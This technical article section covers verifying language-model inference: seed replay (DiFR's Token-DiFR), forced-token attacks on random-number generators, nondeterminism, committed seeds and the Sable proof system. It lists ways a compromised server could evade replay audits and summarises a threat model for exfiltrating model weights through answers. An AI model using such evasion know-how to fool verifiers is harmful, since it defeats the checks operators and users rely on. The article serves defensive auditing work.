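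|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPRNG with a long secret seed | Stops seed and state recovery (inferred) | No protection if the attacker can set the seed (inferred) | Helps only if the numbers bypass the altered code (inferred) | Helps only if the numbers bypass the altered code (inferred) |
| Operating system or processor as the source | Stops seed and state recovery (inferred) | Stops a preset seed but not repeated attempts (inferred) | Helps only if the numbers bypass the altered code (inferred) | Helps only if the numbers bypass the altered code (inferred) |
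| QRNG on a new route | Stops prediction while stored numbers stay secret (inferred) | Stops a preset seed but not repeated attempts (inferred) | Stopped copied images (tested), but leaves later noise exposed when $\eta$ is above 0 (inferred) | Stopped forced tokens (tested), but only reduced the excess of target words in watermarked text (tested) |
| Code signing and reproducible builds | No effect (inferred) | No effect (inferred) | Stop some altered packages, but not changes in memory (inferred) | Stop some altered packages, but not changes in memory (inferred) |
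| Run-time attestation | No effect (inferred) | No effect unless it covers the settings (inferred) | Reveals unapproved code at loading (inferred) | Reveals unapproved code at loading (inferred) |
| Replay from a recorded seed | No effect (inferred) | No effect, because a chosen seed replays correctly (inferred) | Can reveal changed outputs (inferred) | Can reveal changed outputs (inferred) |

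## Checking outputs by replaying a recorded seed

An auditor can check an output using the same seed an attacker would use to predict it. With the model, prompt, settings and seed, the auditor can recompute which token an honest sampler would have picked at each step. A different token in the output points to a rounding difference, a fault or tampering.

In the cat example, tests based on surprisal have to accept "roof", because the model picks it one time in twenty. But if the seed gives $u = 0.62$, the only correct token is "sofa".

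### The Token-DiFR score

*DiFR*, released in November 2025, turns this idea into a test called Token-DiFR. A provider runs the model, and a verifier has a trusted copy of it. The two share a seed for each request. vLLM accepts a seed as an ordinary setting, so the provider doesn't have to change the software or send anything besides the text.

The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the text. The verifier compares each token using the provider's preceding text, so one differing token doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

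At each position, the verifier regenerates the Gumbel noise $g_i$ from the seed, adds it to the logits $\ell_i$ and finds the winning token $\hat t$. With temperature $T$, the score of the provider's token $t^*$ is

$$\delta=\big(\ell_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t}\big)-\big(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*}\big).$$

The score is 0 if the tokens match and small if the verifier nearly chose the provider's token. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removed the provider's token, the score is infinite, so the verifier caps each score before averaging over many tokens.

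In the earlier example of the exponential trick, "floor" won with a ratio of 0.75. At a temperature of 1, another token's score is $\ln(\text{winning ratio}/\text{that token's ratio})$, so "sofa" would score $\ln(0.75/0.375)=0.69$ and "roof" would score 2.80.

### What the test detected

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The reference setup was vLLM with 16-bit numbers, a temperature of 1, top-k of 50 and top-p of 0.95. They also collected honest outputs from two types of GPU, from one GPU or four working together, and from Hugging Face Transformers with vLLM's sampling method added.

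They then changed one thing at a time. One change was quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and which a provider might secretly use to cut costs. The next table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. AUC is the probability that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1 |
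|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The main result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, the corresponding figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1 at about 1,000 tokens.

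A wrong seed is easy to detect from the tokens it changes, even though it leaves most tokens unchanged. With seed 43 instead of the expected seed, 76% of Llama's tokens and 85% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's still matched, because the model had given them probabilities close to 1.

The small temperature change was hard to detect when the verifier had to accept outputs from several kinds of GPU. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

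Another experiment, closer to an attack on the sampler, altered it to ignore the probabilities in 1% of cases and pick at random among the 2 or 32 most likely tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions with Llama. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal the two-token version, but a score that counted only the most extreme values detected it perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

Token-DiFR is also harder to evade than a test based on average surprisal. A provider running a quantised model can adjust the temperature until the average surprisal looks normal. This adjustment made the surprisal test little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

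Without a shared seed, a user can still check a provider at temperature 0. The researchers did this with five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's were close to an 8-bit version, matching the precision each advertised. The other three diverged more, and an older chat template probably explains much of the divergence for two of them. A dishonest provider could pass this check by behaving honestly only at temperature 0. The check also would not detect replaced random numbers, because greedy decoding doesn't use them.

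### Why the same seed can give different tokens

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ gives 0, because $10^8+1$ rounds back to $10^8$, while $(10^8-10^8)+1$ gives 1. Rounding errors in a language model are usually far smaller, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates are almost tied.

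The order depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the model, the low-level routines (kernels) and the number of requests the server processes at once. In some models, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts of the network process a token. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers.

Token-DiFR allows for this by comparing scores with those of honest runs. *DiFR* reports that over 98% of tokens match between provider and verifier, but its figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 99.9% on identical hardware, 97% between two types of GPU and 95% between vLLM and Transformers.

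Speculative decoding, in which the main model checks proposed tokens, further complicates replay. The server would have to record how it arrived at each token so that the verifier could repeat those steps. *DiFR* sketches a method for one version of speculative decoding but doesn't test it.

If the whole computation were reproducible, the verifier could check for exact equality. This is already possible in simple settings. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model handling one request at a time repeats its output exactly when the seed is fixed.

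On busy servers, batch-invariant kernels give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. Their reported overhead varies widely. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls its own kernels' overhead negligible during generation, whereas *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's batch-invariant kernels more than doubled the response time. *BlockLock* instead keeps the shape of each batch fixed, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%. *CoRun* (2026) also pads batches to a repeatable shape. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text normally, then checks the tokens and goes back if it finds a mismatch.

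These methods don't guarantee matching outputs on all hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that even with batch-invariant kernels, outputs can change when the model is split across a different number of GPUs. *EigenAI* (2026), which records the seed and sampling settings in a receipt for each answer, got identical results in all 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs. An older A100 gave slightly different logits, so *EigenAI* recommends a separate group of verifiers for each type of GPU.

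### Replaying a forced token

Suppose the recorded seed gives 0.62, but SeedHijack returns 0.975, which lies in the interval for "roof". Replaying the seed on a clean machine gives "sofa" instead.

*DiFR* has a version of its score for inverse-transform sampling. It places a narrow bell curve of width $s$ around the correct random number $u$ and measures how much of the curve falls inside the interval from $a$ to $b$ that belongs to the provider's token:

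$$\ln\!\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-u}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{a-u}{s}\right)+\varepsilon\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. With $s=0.01$, nearly all of the curve lies inside the interval for "sofa". The interval for "roof" begins 33 widths away, so rounding can't explain the choice of "roof". If the seed had given 0.795 and the provider had written "floor", whose interval starts at 0.8, 31% of the curve would lie inside that interval and the verifier could accept the token.

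Nobody appears to have tested replay against a hijacked generator. You et al. tested only a QRNG as a defence, and *DiFR* tested wrong seeds and a faulty sampler. The claim that replay would expose SeedHijack is therefore an inference, though a strong one for long forced passages. Replay detects a wrong seed within about 100 tokens even though the text is natural, so text chosen by an attacker should be at least as easy to detect.

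A single forced word is much harder to find if the replay isn't exact. Suppose the attacker changes one word in one of every thousand answers. For a 99% chance of including an altered answer, the verifier has to check about 4,600 randomly chosen answers, or 2.3 million tokens at 500 tokens each. Going by *DiFR*'s figures for Llama on identical GPUs, between 23 and 230 honest tokens would score at least 2.80, the score for "roof", and the verifier's filters would have removed about 900 more. The verifier couldn't tell the forced word from these honest tokens by its score. Bit-for-bit replay would produce no such false alarms.

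Replay should also expose a replaced noise tensor in an image model, because the clean machine would produce a visibly different picture. Ordinary hardware differences would probably cause only small changes.

An attacker who controls the server has several ways to avoid detection:

- They can choose a favourable seed before generation and record it truthfully. The replay will match.
- They can send the user one answer and record another. Users can detect this if they can compare their copy with the record.
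- They can put the same malicious code on the verifier's machine, which will then reproduce the forced token.
- They can leave alone the answers that they expect the verifier to check.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, address most of these problems. They consider a compromised server that steals a model's weights by hiding them in its answers. They propose an isolated verifier that replays a secret random sample from a tamper-evident log. They estimate that replay would limit the hidden information for Qwen3-30B-A3B to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, making the theft at least 200 times slower.

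This estimate assumes that the log and verifier are trustworthy and that the attacker can't choose the random numbers. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the protection becomes much weaker if the attacker can select seeds or keep restarting until a suitable one appears. They bound what an attacker could hide but don't run an attack on the generator.

### Keeping the seed secret until the audit

A server that uses a QRNG has to store the numbers if anyone is to replay its answers. Inverse-transform sampling requires storing only a few bytes per token. With the exponential trick, Qwen3 8B would need about 0.6 megabytes per token, or 300 megabytes for a 500-token answer.

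A log of hardware numbers is also weaker evidence than a recorded seed. If malicious code replaces the device's number with 0.975 and logs it, the replay still matches. The auditor can't tell whether the number came from the device unless the device signed it. With a seed, a fixed rule determines every number, so the attacker can't change one without causing a mismatch.

A CSPRNG can combine unpredictability with replay if the operator commits to a secret key in advance:

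1. The operator draws a random 256-bit key and publishes its hash. The hash doesn't reveal the key, but the operator can't switch to another key later without being found out.
2. The user sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each prompt.
3. The server computes the seed from the key, the nonce and the request's number, using a cryptographic function, and generates the answer with a CSPRNG.
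4. The operator later gives the key to an auditor, who checks it against the hash, recomputes the seed and replays the answer.

Outsiders can't predict the numbers without the key, and the operator can't choose a key to suit a nonce that arrives later. The operator should change keys regularly, because anyone who learns a key can compute every seed derived from it. Malicious code on the server can still read the key and predict outputs, but it can't force a different token without causing a mismatch.

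Rinberg and colleagues recommend a similar derivation that uses a secret key and a secure hash function, and they expect it to require little computation compared with running the model. None of these studies tested the full procedure with a published commitment and later disclosure.

### Proving that the sampler followed the seed

The closest working system is Sable (Solberg, 2026), which replaces the auditor's replay with a mathematical proof. The server proves that a particular model produced every token from a given prompt and seed, and the checker doesn't need the model's weights.

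The seed is a SHA-256 hash of the user's 256-bit nonce, the prompt, the sampling settings and a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each token, another hash function turns the seed and the token's position into a 30-bit random number. The sampler then uses inverse-transform sampling with whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between machines. In the cat example, the sampling weights are 4,096 for "mat", 2,458 for "sofa", 1,229 for "floor" and 410 for "roof", a total of 8,193. A random fraction of 0.62 gives position 5,079, which belongs to "sofa". A server that wrote "roof" couldn't produce a valid proof if the cryptography holds.

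This certainty is expensive. The table gives the costs for Qwen2.5-32B with a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Price at public GPU rates | 6.4 cents |
| Size of the proof | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to check the proof | 19 seconds on one CPU core |

Across the tested lengths, creating a proof for this model took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The whole-number version of the model is also less accurate. Its most likely token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%.

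Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. The current version therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a similar system from Anthropic, hides the weights, but according to Solberg it doesn't check sampling, so it would not detect a replaced random number.

Sable doesn't stop a server from refusing requests until a nonce gives a favorable seed. Solberg suggests that users either count refusals or send their nonces only under an arrangement that obliges the server to answer. Users can also search for a favorable seed, because the server contributes no secret to it. With an open model, a user can try many nonces in private and submit the one that gives the most embarrassing answer, and the proof will still be valid. Adding a committed secret from the server to the seed would prevent this.
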